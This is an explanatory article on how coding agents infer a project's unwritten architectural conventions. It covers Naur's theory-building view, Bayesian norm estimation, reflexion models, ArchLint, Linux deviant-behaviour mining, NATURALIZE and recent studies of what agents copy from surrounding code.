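# Coding agents and unwritten architectural conventions

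## What an unwritten architectural convention is and why following one takes inference

Software architecture is the division of a program into parts and the rules for which parts may depend on which. Developers write down some of these rules and leave many unwritten. An unwritten architectural convention is a regular way of arranging code that a project's developers rely on and expect new code to follow, but that nobody has documented. Newcomers learn these conventions by reading the code and talking to colleagues.

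Coding agents have made such conventions a practical problem. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model whose tools let it read and write files and run programs. Given a request for a feature, it explores the project, edits files and submits a patch (a proposed set of changes) with little human help. As of May 2026, the agent Claude Code had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's own codebase, according to a figure cited in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026). But working code doesn't always fit the project it goes into. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that people still have to substantially revise agents' patches to real projects because the agents fail to follow project-specific conventions.

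### A web shop with an unwritten rule

A hypothetical small web shop has twenty request handlers, functions that each answer one kind of request from a customer's browser, such as showing a product or taking a payment. All twenty use the database only through functions in a folder named `data`, which send the queries. Nobody has written down that handlers must work this way, and no tool checks that they do.

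The `data` folder also keeps baskets and orders separate for the rest of the code. The database stores both in a single table, since every order begins as a basket, and uses a status column to tell them apart. Code outside `data` never touches that column and gets either a basket or an order from the folder. This separation is part of the shop's domain model, meaning the business concepts as the code names, separates and relates them. To the people who run the shop, baskets and orders are different things, since a customer can abandon a basket and the warehouse has to post an order.

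Now someone asks a coding agent for a page that shows customers how much they have spent this year. The agent finds the table, works out the status column, and writes a twenty-first handler that queries the database directly and adds up the paid rows. The total is correct. All the project's tests pass, including new ones that the agent wrote for the page. (A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the expected one.)

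Three months later the shop starts giving partial refunds. A maintainer, one of the developers who decide which patches the project accepts, changes the function in `data` that calculates what an order cost. Every page that gets its figures from `data` is then correct. The spending page still adds up the old amounts, and no test catches the error, because refunds didn't exist when the agent wrote the tests.

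The shop is a made-up example, but its rule is a common one. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) includes a sample context file, the instruction file that an agent loads at the start of each session, that allows only one folder to import the database library.

### Why such rules stay unwritten

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) makes the classic argument that writing the rule down will never be quite enough. Naur holds that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He uses "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which a person who has a theory can do a certain thing and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which aspect of the world each part of the text matches,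 which is roughly what it means to know the domain model. The programmer can also say why each part is the way it is and, when someone asks for a change, see how the new demand resembles something the program already does.

Most of the argument depends on that last ability. Naur compares recognizing such similarities to recognizing faces or tunes. People do it without being able to state their criteria, so the criteria can't be written down in a document.

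Naur's main case concerns a good compiler written by group A. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and got the full annotated program text, much written design discussion, and personal advice from group A. When group B submitted its designs for review, several major ones didn't use facilities the compiler already had, and instead added patches that, in Naur's account, destroyed the power and simplicity of its structure. Members of group A spotted these problems at once and proposed simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it useless.

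This is an anecdote from one project. Group B was competent and motivated, and it had documentation that discussed the neglected facilities at length, but it still didn't see that its problem called for them. Writing a convention down therefore helps, but programmers still have to recognise when it applies. Naur also explains why ordinary testing gives no warning. A change can usually be made "in many different ways, all correct", only some of which suit the theory of the program.

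He concludes that re-establishing a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". If that were right, coding agents would have little hope of recovering the theory, since they start each session with no memory of the project and have little besides its files to go on. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, argues instead that because agents keep nothing in mind between sessions, the theory has to exist outside minds, and that it does so mainly in the code. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for well-written natural language. But Monperrus also grants that goals, values and the reasons behind a choice can't be executed. They survive only in comments and names, which running the program doesn't check. In the shop, the code shows that twenty handlers use `data`, but not whether a maintainer would reject a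 twenty-first that didn't.

There is some experimental evidence on how much an agent can do with code alone. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, on programming tasks from specialised projects, and it solved 19.1% of them. Giving it the source code of everything the correct solution depended on raised that rate by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. Adding summaries of the project's domain knowledge, which the agent had written beforehand, raised the rate by only another 4.8% in relative terms.

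In one of the failures, the agent had to set up a system that searches a collection of documents by turning texts into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are similar. Elsewhere in the project, the code wrapped each user's query in a template before turning it into a vector. The stored documents needed the same template so that their vectors could be compared properly with those of the queries, but nobody had stated this, and the agent left the template out. It also didn't register its language-model function with a shared router that supplies such functions to other parts of the program. Without the registration, those parts silently fall back to a default model. The agent's code ran without error but failed every test. Its record of the session contains no sign that it had looked for either requirement or suspected that one existed.

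Having the agent practice on existing code worked better. Jiang and colleagues deleted the bodies of existing functions, had the agent rewrite them, ran the old and new versions on the same inputs, and saved what the agent learned from the differences. With these notes, the agent solved 16.7% more tasks, in relative terms, than with the best competing method. This is evidence against the strict form of Naur's conclusion, at least for conventions that affect what a program outputs. The method wouldn't help with the web shop. Until the refunds arrive, a handler that bypasses `data` returns the same page as one that doesn't, so the agent would have no difference to learn from.

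Human colleagues fill this sort of gap by asking. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software agents, one of whom complained that much project knowledge passes by word of mouth and that "the model has no way to ask". This is partly a design choice, since some teams set their agents to pause and consult a person when knowledge is missing. In a follow-up survey, 83.5% of the practitioners who rated this practice called it effective. Pausing helps only if the agent notices that something is missing, which the agent in the document-search task did not. Sometimes nobody is left who knows the answer. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that got stuck in week eight of a course, when simple changes kept breaking things and no member could explain why the team had made certain design decisions. Storey argues that people should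 record intent when they make a decision, because recovering it later is difficult and sometimes impossible. However, a survey of 395 developers cited by Ghimire and Damian found that architecture documentation was mostly incomplete, informal and out of date.

### Erosion and drift

*Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992) is the source of the standard vocabulary for what happens when people ignore these rules. It describes an architecture as a set of elements, a form (the constraints on the elements and on the relations between them) and a rationale. In the web shop, the code contains all the elements, and the form is at least visible as a pattern, but the rationale is missing.

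In their terms, architectural erosion comes from violating the architecture, which they compare to removing load-bearing walls. Architectural drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture. Drift causes fewer disasters, but it makes the program harder to adapt because the program's form becomes less coherent and clear. It also leads to erosion, since an architecture that has become obscure is much easier to violate.

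If the shop's rule is real, the spending page is erosion, because it breaks that rule. It would have been drift if the agent had respected `data` but added a new function there for fetching a customer's orders, next to two existing functions that do nearly the same thing. One such addition breaks no rule, but after thirty, newcomers can't tell which function to use, the folder no longer looks like the place where the shop's code defines an order, and the next direct query doesn't stand out. Later authors often use "erosion" for any divergence between the intended and the implemented architecture, as *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021) does. The narrower sense is worth keeping for agents because a tool can look for a broken rule but has no single line to flag when the code loses coherence.

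Perry and Wolf also insist on separating load-bearing elements from decorative ones, and on leaving implementers free where the architect has set no constraint. An agent can therefore also go wrong by treating every regularity in a codebase as a rule. It will then copy accidental patterns and refuse sensible shortcuts.

### How probable is the rule?

Specification inference means working out what is required from indirect evidence when no complete statement of it exists. For the shop, this means estimating how probable it is that a candidate norm holds, given the code, its history and the request. A norm is a convention stated precisely. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, write a norm as four items: the rule, its scope (the files it governs), the condition that activates it, and any exception. A candidate for the shop would have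 "go through `data`" as its rule, request handlers as its scope, reading or writing shop data as its condition, and no exception known so far.

Bayes' rule gives the form of the answer. The probability of the norm after seeing the evidence depends on how probable the norm was beforehand and on how much better it predicts the evidence than the alternative does. Let N stand for "the norm holds", H for "this is mere habit" and E for the evidence, and suppose for simplicity that N and H are the only possibilities. Then:

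P(N | E) = P(E | N) × P(N) / [P(E | N) × P(N) + P(E | H) × P(H)]

Here P(N) is the prior, the probability before seeing the evidence, and P(E | N) is the probability of finding that evidence if the norm holds.

In an invented example, each place in the code that needs the database goes through `data` with probability 0.98 if doing so is a rule, since people sometimes slip, and 0.80 if it is only a habit. Before looking, the agent gives a rule of this kind a 10% chance. It then finds twenty handlers that all go through `data`. If the handlers were written independently, the probability of this is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.668, under a rule and 0.80²⁰, or about 0.0115, under a habit. The evidence is about 58 times likelier under a rule, so the odds of a rule rise from 1 to 9 to about 6.4 to 1, a probability of about 87%.

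Each row of the table changes one thing about that evidence.

| What the agent finds | Times likelier under a rule than under habit | Probability of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent handlers, all using `data` | 57.9 | 87% |
| Nineteen independent handlers using it, one not | 4.7 | 34% |
| Twenty compliant handlers, copied from four templates | 2.3 | 20% |
| Twenty compliant handlers, copied from one template | 1.2 | 12% |
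| Twenty independent compliant handlers, where habit alone gives 98% compliance | 1.0 | 10% |

Copied code can make a raw count of examples very misleading. If a developer wrote one handler and pasted it nineteen times, the twenty files reflect one decision and count as one observation. Real codebases are full of pasted code, and agents add to it. The bottom row shows a worse case, which could arise if the shop's web framework generates new handlers with the call to `data` already in them. Habit would then produce the same code as a rule would, and a thousand more handlers would leave the probability at 10%.

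A different kind of evidence can still help. Suppose the project's history contains a change in which a maintainer moved someone's direct query into `data`, and that such a change is ten times as likely under a rule as under habit. Added to the single-template case, this evidence raises the probability of a rule from 12% to about 58%, far more than the nineteen pasted copies did.

The same reasoning applies to a rule's scope. Suppose a nightly stock report queries the database directly. The probability of this is 0.02 if the rule covers all code, but 0.20 if it covers only request handlers, because then only habit would discourage developers from writing the report that way. The report therefore favours the narrower scope by ten to one, and is no evidence against the rule for handlers.

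The prior matters too, and nobody has a good way to set it. The twenty independent handlers raise a prior of 1% to only 37%, but raise a prior of 50% to 98%. A rough estimate is often enough, since using `data` takes the agent a few lines, while breaking a real rule may create days of work for the maintainers. Even if the probability that the rule exists is only 12%, complying is the better choice if a violation would do more than about seven times as much harm as following a rule that doesn't exist. The estimate matters more when complying takes a lot of work or when two conventions conflict.

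Researchers were doing this kind of calculation on real code well before there were coding agents. *From Uncertainty to Belief* (Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues, 2006) infers which functions in C programs provide a resource that the program must later release, and which functions release it. In its smallest example, which is three lines long, `fopen` opens a file, `fread` reads from it and `fclose` closes it. Treating the three functions as unknown, the paper lists all eight combinations of roles and scores each by multiplying rough weights. One weight reflects the assumption that any given piece of code is correct nine times out of ten, and others reflect prior guesses, such as a 30% chance that a function releases what it receives. The most probable combination, at 48%, was the true one, and the probability that `fclose` releases the file rose from 30% to about 52%. Three lines provide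 little evidence, but the method combines evidence from a whole codebase. Although its inputs were "often tendencies and not laws", it labelled functions in five large programs, including the Linux kernel, with 80–90% accuracy from no initial labels.

They had an advantage that an agent working on the web shop lacks. A wrong guess about `fclose` would imply that the code has a bug, either a leak or the use of a file after its release. Most code isn't buggy, so wrong guesses quickly become improbable. The agent can't rule out guesses about the `data` folder this way, because the shop runs whichever guess is right. It has to rely on regularities in the code, the code's history and whatever people have written.

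### Five steps at which an agent can fail

Several different mistakes could have produced the same direct query in the spending page, so the patch doesn't show which one occurred. Splitting the task into five steps helps distinguish them.

1. Finding the evidence. The agent has to open enough handlers, or enough of the history, for the pattern to show. An agent that reads only the database schema never gets that far. The document-search agent that Jiang and colleagues studied failed here: it never went looking.
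2. Inferring the rule. The agent has seen twenty handlers use `data` and has to judge whether that is a requirement or a habit, which is the calculation above.
3. Setting its scope. The agent has to decide which code the rule governs and what the exceptions are. He and colleagues describe a patch to Tiktoken, a library that splits text into units for language models. The agent kept a repair step for malformed characters on the existing path, where the task description asked for it, and left it out of the new path that it was adding, where the same norm applied. The patch passed all 18 functional checks.
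4. Applying it. An agent can have the right rule with the right scope and still write the direct query. Ghimire and Damian cite work in which agents followed instructions less well as a session went on.
5. Having a violation noticed. If the agent doesn't catch its own mistake, a test, a checking tool or a reviewer has to. In the shop no test covers the rule and no tool checks it, so everything depends on the reviewer. One engineer told Lyu and colleagues that a week's changes used to come to a few hundred lines and now come to ten or twenty thousand, and that people have started to give up reading them.

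## Comparing the intended architecture with the code: reflexion models

In the web shop, only a reviewer could have caught the spending page. A tool could have caught it too if somebody had first written down which parts of the code may use which. Conformance checking compares code with a stated architecture to find such violations. An architect still has to infer the rules and state them before the tool can check the code.

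*Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995) introduced the best-known method. The box-and-arrow sketches that engineers draw on whiteboards help people think about a program, but they are almost always inaccurate about its code. Other tools of the time derived accurate diagrams from the code, but these could differ from what the engineer had in mind. A reflexion model keeps the engineer's sketch and marks where the code departs from it.

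### A three-part example

Suppose an engineer at the web shop draws three boxes, for the handlers, the `data` folder and the database library. She adds an arrow for each dependency she expects. Handlers call `data`, and `data` calls the library. She also draws an arrow from `data` back to the handlers, because she remembers that saving an order used to clear stored copies of pages that showed it.

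Next, an extraction tool lists every function call in the source code. The engineer then writes a map that assigns source files to boxes, using patterns so that she doesn't have to name each file. In an example from NetBSD, a version of the Unix operating system, the line `file=.*pager.* mapTo=Pager` assigns every function to the Pager box if its file has "pager" in the name. The shop needs three such lines, one for each box.

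The reflexion tool now replaces the two ends of each call with the boxes they belong to, so a call from the spending page to the library's query function becomes an arrow from Handlers to Database library. Let D be the set of arrows the engineer drew and C the set of arrows that the calls produce. Then:

convergences = C ∩ D (expected and found)

divergences = C \ D (found but not expected)

absences = D \ C (expected but not found)

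With invented counts, the shop's result looks like this.

| Arrow | Drawn by the engineer | Calls in the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers → Data | yes | 46 | convergence |
| Data → Database library | yes | 31 | convergence |
| Handlers → Database library | no | 2 | divergence |
| Data → Handlers | yes | 0 | absence |

The engineer selects the divergence and gets a list of the two calls behind it, both in the spending page. The absence is there because somebody deleted the stored pages two years ago and nobody updated the sketch. The engineer erases that arrow and runs the tool again.

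The computation is simple and doesn't take into account what the boxes mean. One call is enough to make an arrow, so Handlers → Data would still be a convergence if nineteen of the twenty older handlers had stopped using `data`. Code that the map doesn't cover produces no arrows. If the engineer forgot to map the folder containing the shop's nightly stock report, the report's direct queries won't appear.

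### The Excel trial

The largest system in the 1995 paper was Microsoft Excel, which had about 1.2 million lines of C. A Microsoft engineer was planning an experimental restructuring and wanted to know how closely the code matched a sketch of 15 parts. Over four weeks, the engineer computed reflexion models several times a day. The extraction tool found 119,637 calls and references to global data, and the map from code to parts grew to 971 lines. One run took a little over two minutes.

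A follow-up paper, *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1997), reports that the work took more than four weeks and that the map had over 1,600 entries. Much of the mismatch was still unexamined at the end, nearly all of it in parts of Excel that didn't matter for the task. The engineer was happy with the method and is quoted on a University of Washington course slide as saying "it allowed me to pinpoint the deviations". This is one user's opinion, with no comparison to doing the same job another way.

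The Excel engineer wanted to understand the program, and could leave a divergence alone once it made sense. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (2001), in *Software reflexion models*, describe the technique's purpose as exploiting the gap between design and code "rather than removing" it. The technique also requires somebody who can draw a plausible sketch of the system. The only limitation Murphy lists in the University of British Columbia's *Software Reflexion Model Critique* is that the engineer must already know something about the system.

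### What people do with the violations

Other users did want to remove the gap, but finding violations was easier than removing them. Buckley, Ali and colleagues (2015), in *Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation*, watched five experienced developers apply a reflexion tool to commercial Java systems at four financial-services companies. Four of the five were architects responsible for the systems, which ranged from 38,000 to 2.2 million lines. When the researchers asked four to seven months later what had changed, nobody had removed more than half of the violations, two participants had removed none, and nobody planned to deal with the rest.

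Only one participant had changed any code. He redirected a small group of calls to an existing interface, the set of functions through which other parts were supposed to reach that part of the system. Participants more often changed the sketch. One chief architect had expected the parts of an insurance-claims system to communicate only through such interfaces, but found code that bypassed them. When he raised this with the developers, "They said no way", he reported, because using the interfaces would have slowed the system down too much. He agreed and added the shortcuts to his sketch. A second company also left its code unchanged for performance reasons. In a third, the unexpected dependencies were so widespread that removing them would have taken a lot of work, and the architect thought they did the architecture no harm.

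"Violation" is a misleading word for what the tool finds. A divergence shows that the code and the sketch differ, and either one may be wrong. The map may also be wrong. Three participants had put code in the wrong box, and in two of those cases correcting the map removed a violation. Sometimes there is a good reason for the code's structure that the architect has forgotten or never knew. One participant thought that a class (a unit of Java code) was in the wrong place and tried moving it in the model before changing the code. The tool showed that the move would create a circular dependency, in which parts of the program depend on each other. He said "That's why" and put it back. Buckley and colleagues conclude that "conformance" is also a misnomer, because it implies that the code should always be changed to fit the architecture, and they prefer "consistency".

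Participants also said that they had no people to spare, that new features came first, and that other code had come to depend on the violations, so we can't conclude that the surviving violations were mostly harmless. Editing the sketch can also hide real problems. Buckley and colleagues describe an earlier two-year study at IBM in which a change to the model concealed several trivial violations, which then grew into bigger ones. Five cases are too few to establish how often the code was right.

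An architecture diagram is therefore inconclusive evidence of the current rules. A coding agent that followed the claims system's original diagram would have added the slow calls that the developers had deliberately avoided.

Checks probably work better on new code. Buckley and colleagues suggest warning developers as they introduce a violation, before anything else depends on it. Ghimire and Damian cite evidence that teams can catch and fix violations before each release if a check runs automatically on every change. An agent's patch is new code, so checks should work better on it too, provided somebody has stated the right rule.

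### Mining violations from version history

Drawing and maintaining the sketch takes an expert's time. *Mining Architectural Violations from Version History* (Maffort, Valente and colleagues, 2015) presents ArchLint, a tool designed to avoid most of this work. An architect must still say which classes belong to which component, but ArchLint infers the allowed dependencies. It assumes that few classes in a component contain a given violation and that developers have tended to remove the violation when they found it.

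One of ArchLint's four heuristics fits the web shop closely. It flags a dependency if few classes in the component have it, many classes that once had it have lost it, and some other component is the main user of the same target. In the shop, 1 of 21 handlers uses the database library, just under 5%, and `data` is the library's main user. Suppose three older handlers once queried the database directly and developers later moved those queries into `data`. Then three of the four handlers that ever had the dependency have lost it, a deletion rate of 75%. ArchLint starts with strict thresholds and loosens them step by step, and it would flag the spending page after a few rounds. But if no handler had ever broken the rule before, there would be no past corrections to detect, so the deletion rate would be zero and ArchLint would give no warning.

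Another heuristic looks for missing dependencies, where most classes in a component have a dependency and the exceptions have tended to acquire it later. A third is a variant of the one above that looks at a single target class and doesn't require a main user. The last looks for pairs of components that depend on each other very unequally and treats dependencies in the less common direction as suspect.

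Maffort and colleagues asked the senior architects of two Brazilian information systems to judge the warnings. Precision, the share of warnings that were real violations, was 62.7% on one system and 53.8% on the other. For Lucene, an open-source search library, they used a reflexion model by other researchers instead of an architect's judgment, and precision was 59.2%. Precision varied widely between heuristics. On the first system, all warnings from two of the heuristics for forbidden dependencies were real violations, compared with only 34.2% of the 325 warnings from the single-class variant.

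The researchers also built a reflexion model of that system for comparison. It found 75 forbidden dependencies. ArchLint found the same 75 and another 179, but also raised 214 false alarms. The reflexion model found none of the 111 missing dependencies that ArchLint found, because of the weakness already seen in the shop example. In a component of 311 classes, one class that uses the database framework is enough for the whole arrow to count as a convergence.

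The false alarms show that a system's history can't reveal every exception to a rule. In the first system, 88.5% of the classes for business concepts inherited from a class that logs changes to sensitive data, and more than half of those created without this inheritance had it added later. ArchLint therefore flagged the class for Brazilian states. The architect rejected the warning because the list of states hardly ever changes and needs no log. Both the count and the history pointed to a rule for all business classes, and recognizing the exception required knowing what the log was for.

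ArchLint can also make the opposite error and miss violations that have become normal. In Lucene, it missed dependencies between the search and storage components. The reference model allowed none, but 32% of the storage classes contained one, and developers had removed only 6% of these over time. Maffort and colleagues suspect that the architecture had changed, which raises the same question as the claims system did.

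### Checking code against recorded decisions

Some projects keep architectural decision records, short text files that each describe a decision, its context and its consequences. These state the intention directly, but in prose, which ordinary conformance tools can't use. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, used language models to check code against 980 records from 109 open-source projects.

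For each decision, a search step retrieved the five code snippets whose text was most similar to it. A first model, Marco-o1, then labelled the code as compliant, not compliant, or insufficient to judge. Three other models, given the same material and Marco-o1's answer, either agreed or disagreed with it. People checked a sample of 305 decisions by hand. Marco-o1 was right on 91.1% of them, and the other three on between 82.9% and 90.4%. Marco-o1 correctly labelled 87.6% of the violations, but did worst on cases where the code was insufficient, correctly labelling only 68.8% of them.

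These figures probably overstate how well the method finds violations across a whole project. The human checkers reviewed the same input as the models, so accuracy mostly measures how well a model judged five snippets. If the search step missed the one file that breaks a decision, no later step could recover it. The models also had instructions to answer "not compliant" when no snippet showed any trace of the decision, which mixes real violations with failed searches. And the study treated records marked "proposed" as accepted, so it could count code as violating a proposal that nobody adopted.

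Su and colleagues sorted the 92 cases that models had misjudged. Of these, 42% were decisions about infrastructure and deployment, which the models often misjudged because the answer depended on configuration or specialised tools. Another 26% concerned broad principles without clear requirements, and 17% concerned interactions between modules. All four models were small, with 7.6 to 14.8 billion parameters. A current agent that can search the repository should do better, but it would still lack any evidence that exists only outside the repository.

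### Import rules and misplaced business logic

Rules about imports suit all of these methods, because an import names its target in the code. Even so, Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten checkers reported, on average, only 77% of the dependencies in the test code. Connections that form only while a program runs are even harder to detect. One of Buckley's participants had a system that called an outside workflow engine, which later sent events back into his code, and he couldn't see how the tool would capture the return path.

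Misplaced business logic is a harder problem because it can occur without a forbidden import. Suppose the agent in the web shop had obeyed the rule and written a spending page that fetched the customer's paid orders from `data` and added up the original prices itself. Every call would follow an arrow that the engineer drew. In the reflexion model, the divergence would disappear and the arrow from Handlers to Data would stand for 47 calls instead of 46. When partial refunds arrived, the page would be wrong in the same way as before, because the code would calculate what an order cost in two places.

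Three of Buckley's five participants wanted a model closer to this level, with boxes for features or user goals instead of folders. One of them added that mapping the code to such boxes would be difficult because the code for one feature is usually scattered across many files. A language model could try to check the shop's code against a recorded decision that only `data` may work out what an order cost, but nobody has recorded such a decision.

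## Taking rules from what most of the code does: Linux locks and NATURALIZE

When nobody has written a rule down, a tool can look for it by working out what most of the code does and treating the exceptions as suspect. Engler, Chen and colleagues tried this on Linux and OpenBSD in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001). They could already check code against a rule, but somebody had to supply the rules. In Linux, hundreds or thousands of developers had built up conventions without coordinating, and had documented almost none of them.

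### Beliefs that code must hold and beliefs it may hold

The method looks for programmers' beliefs, meaning the assumptions behind a piece of code. Engler and colleagues call a belief that can be inferred with certainty a MUST belief. In C, for example, a pointer holds the memory address of some data, or null if there is no data. Reading through a null pointer can crash the program, so anyone who writes code that reads through a pointer must believe that it isn't null. One Linux driver (code that operates a device) checked whether a pointer named `card` was null and, if it was, printed an error message containing data read through `card`. The read implies that `card` isn't null, which contradicts the result of the check, so a tool can report an error without knowing what the driver is for.

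A MAY belief could be a coincidence. If a function calls `spin_lock` and then `spin_unlock`, the two calls belong together, because a lock keeps two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, and code that never releases it can leave other code waiting. But a function might also open a file and then print a message, and no rule connects those. Both cases appear in the code as one call followed by another, so the tool has to count how often each pair occurs.

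The method uses templates, which are rules with blanks, such as "function A must be paired with function B". A program fills the blanks with real function names and at first treats every pair as a rule. For each pair, it counts the paths through the code that call A and how many of those then call B. Linux has too many functions to try every pair, so the researchers extracted about 130,000 distinct sequences of related calls from version 2.4.1 and kept only plausible pairs, giving extra weight to names that contained words like "lock" or "release".

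### Ranking the candidate rules

Let n be the number of paths on which A occurs and e the number on which B follows. The ranking uses a z-statistic:

z = (e/n − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

The numerator is the amount by which the observed share exceeds 90%. The denominator is how much that share would typically vary by chance if the true figure were 90%. For a pair that holds on 99 of 100 paths, z is 0.09 / 0.03, or 3.0. For a pair that holds on 4 of 5, it is −0.10 / 0.134, or about −0.75. Each pair has one exception, but the exception to the first is much more likely to be a mistake.

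| Paths with A | Paths where B follows | Share | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 99.9% | 10.4 |
| 100 | 99 | 99% | 3.0 |
| 21 | 20 | 95.2% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | −0.75 |

The third row matches the web shop, where 20 of 21 handlers go through `data`. The spending page would appear on the list, but well below the exceptions to rules with hundreds of examples.

A z-score ranks candidate rules but, unlike the Bayesian calculation for the shop, doesn't give the probability that a rule exists. The 90% is also an assumption. Engler and colleagues first tried accepting every rule above a cut-off, but a low cut-off produced a great many false alarms and a high one left nothing interesting. They did much better by sorting the individual violations and having a person read from the top until too many were false.

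### The errors in Linux and OpenBSD

The researchers built six checkers, some using contradictions and some using counts. The table combines their main results, with false alarms in brackets.

| What the checker looks for | Evidence | Errors in Linux | Errors in OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory or redundant null checks | contradiction | 205 (40) | not reported |
| Unsafe use of addresses supplied by user programs | contradiction | 17 (16, one version only) | 18 (3) |
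| Missing check that a function succeeded | counting | 154 (16) | 41 (21) |
| Use of memory after releasing it | counting | 23 (11) | not reported |
| A without the B that should follow | counting | 23 (11) | not reported |

The third row is the best evidence that counting can recover rules nobody wrote down. Some functions return null when they fail, so their callers have to check the result. The checker identified these functions by how often callers checked. Of the 154 Linux errors, 102 involved functions that the researchers hadn't known could return null.

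The errors in the last row were mostly on rarely used code paths. For example, a sound driver took the lock for the whole kernel (the core of the operating system). On one early exit, it undid several other steps but did not release the lock. Someone had copied the same mistake into four other drivers.

The researchers stopped reading each list when false alarms became too frequent, and these counts cover only the part they read. The counts therefore make the method look more precise than it would be on a full list. The paper doesn't estimate how many errors the checkers missed. The researchers weren't kernel developers and could have misjudged some cases, but they sent almost all the errors to kernel developers, and many of the reports led to fixes.

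### NATURALIZE: scoring names and layout

A statistical language model doesn't need anyone to think of templates, because it learns which pieces of text tend to follow which. In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) used one to build NATURALIZE, which learns a project's naming and formatting habits. They distinguish laws, which a project states and enforces, from mores, which are common practices that nobody has stated, and NATURALIZE is meant for mores.

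The model splits code into tokens, such as names, operators and brackets, and estimates the probability of each token from the four before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability P(y) of a whole snippet y. The score of a snippet with N tokens is:

s(y) = (1/N) × log P(y)

A higher score means the snippet is more like the rest of the project. To suggest a new name, the tool collects names that appear in similar contexts elsewhere in the project, substitutes each one, and compares scores. It makes a suggestion only if the best alternative scores higher than the original by more than a set threshold.

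Suppose a shop handler calls a variable `o` where other handlers use `order`. If the snippet has ten tokens and the model gives the version with `order` 100 times the probability, the scores differ by log(100)/10, or about 0.46, and the tool suggests `order` if the threshold is below that. By itself, this method would replace every rare name with a common one, including names that are rare because the code does something unusual. The model therefore also learns where rare names tend to occur, so the tool can keep a rare name that fits.

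*A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) explains why statistics of this kind work on code. Developers prefer to write and read code in familiar forms because these are easier to understand, which makes code even more predictable than ordinary text.

Reviewers also care about these habits. The 2014 study examined 169 randomly chosen code reviews at Microsoft, and 38% contained comments about conventions, with a margin of error from 31% to 46%. Naming came up in 24% of reviews and formatting in 9%. In one review, a colleague objected to the parameter names `res` and `str`, and the author changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`.

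The researchers tested the suggestions on ten popular Java projects by training the model on all but one file of a project and having it suggest names in the remaining file. When the tool could skip the half of cases where the model was least confident, its top suggestion matched the original name 94% of the time. This measures how predictable the names were, because the original counts as correct even if it was a bad name.

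Asking the developers is a better test. The researchers sent 18 high-confidence renamings to five projects. Four projects accepted 14 of the 15 they received, and the fifth never responded. One suggestion to JUnit, a testing tool, was to rename a variable from `e` to `t`. The developers refused because their convention was to use `e` everywhere. When the researchers showed them where JUnit's code used `t`, the developers changed all of those to `e`. NATURALIZE had found a real inconsistency, but its suggestion would have moved the code further from the convention.

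### What current agents do with the code around them

The Linux study is from 2001 and NATURALIZE is from 2014, and a model that uses only the previous four tokens is tiny by today's standards. Current language models do something related implicitly when they imitate the code they have just read, but without being given a template or a threshold, and possibly without counting how often a pattern occurs.

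Zhu, Xu and colleagues measured this imitation in *Precedent or Intent?* (2026). They built a small task-management program with six request handlers, three for tasks and three for projects, and asked four agents to add another handler for tasks. The agents included ones built on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol. Each of six experiments examined one choice, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text. The tests accepted either option.

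With no handlers to copy, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 trials. When all six existing handlers did the opposite, the agents followed them, again in 359 of 360 trials. The researchers had told the agents to follow existing conventions without saying what they were.

When the existing handlers disagreed, counting examples across the whole codebase was a poor way to predict which option agents would choose. If the three task handlers used one option and the three project handlers used the other, agents followed the task handlers 96% of the time, even though the count was tied. In 45 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose an identifier format when some project handlers differed from the task handlers. It discussed the conflict in 22 of them and followed the task handlers anyway. Which file contained an example could matter more than the number of examples. In one setting,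 Sonnet followed a single example in the handler that lists tasks in 11 of 15 runs, but never followed two examples in the other task handlers.

Giving more weight to nearby code is often sensible, since conventions can differ between parts of a project. In the shop, it would lead an agent to copy other handlers rather than the nightly stock report. But Zhu and colleagues couldn't explain why the list handler had so much influence, so what an agent copies can depend on details unrelated to which convention the maintainers prefer.

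### When the majority is wrong

Both older methods assume that what most of the code does is right. Engler and colleagues write that programmers "are usually right", and that if they aren't, there are bigger problems than a few bugs. The assumption is reasonable for locks in an operating system, because code that often got them wrong would hardly run.

It holds less well elsewhere. *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors* (Amann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) tested four tools that learn common ways of calling Java libraries and report departures from them. The researchers reviewed each tool's top findings on five projects, and only 17 of the 230 were real mistakes. The best tool was right 11.4% of the time. Of the false alarms, 34.3% were uncommon but correct code. For example, most code reads both the key and the value from a Java key-value pair, so the tools flagged code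 that needed only one. Another 19.2% were correct alternatives to the usual approach. Amann and colleagues call it a "naive assumption" that a departure from the most frequent usage is a mistake.

Several differences probably explain the contrast with Linux, where about two thirds of the reported pairing errors were real. Engler and colleagues chose templates for things programmers usually have to do, such as releasing a resource after acquiring it, while the Java tools learned rules from any calls that often occurred together. Linux also has far more code to count than a typical Java project.

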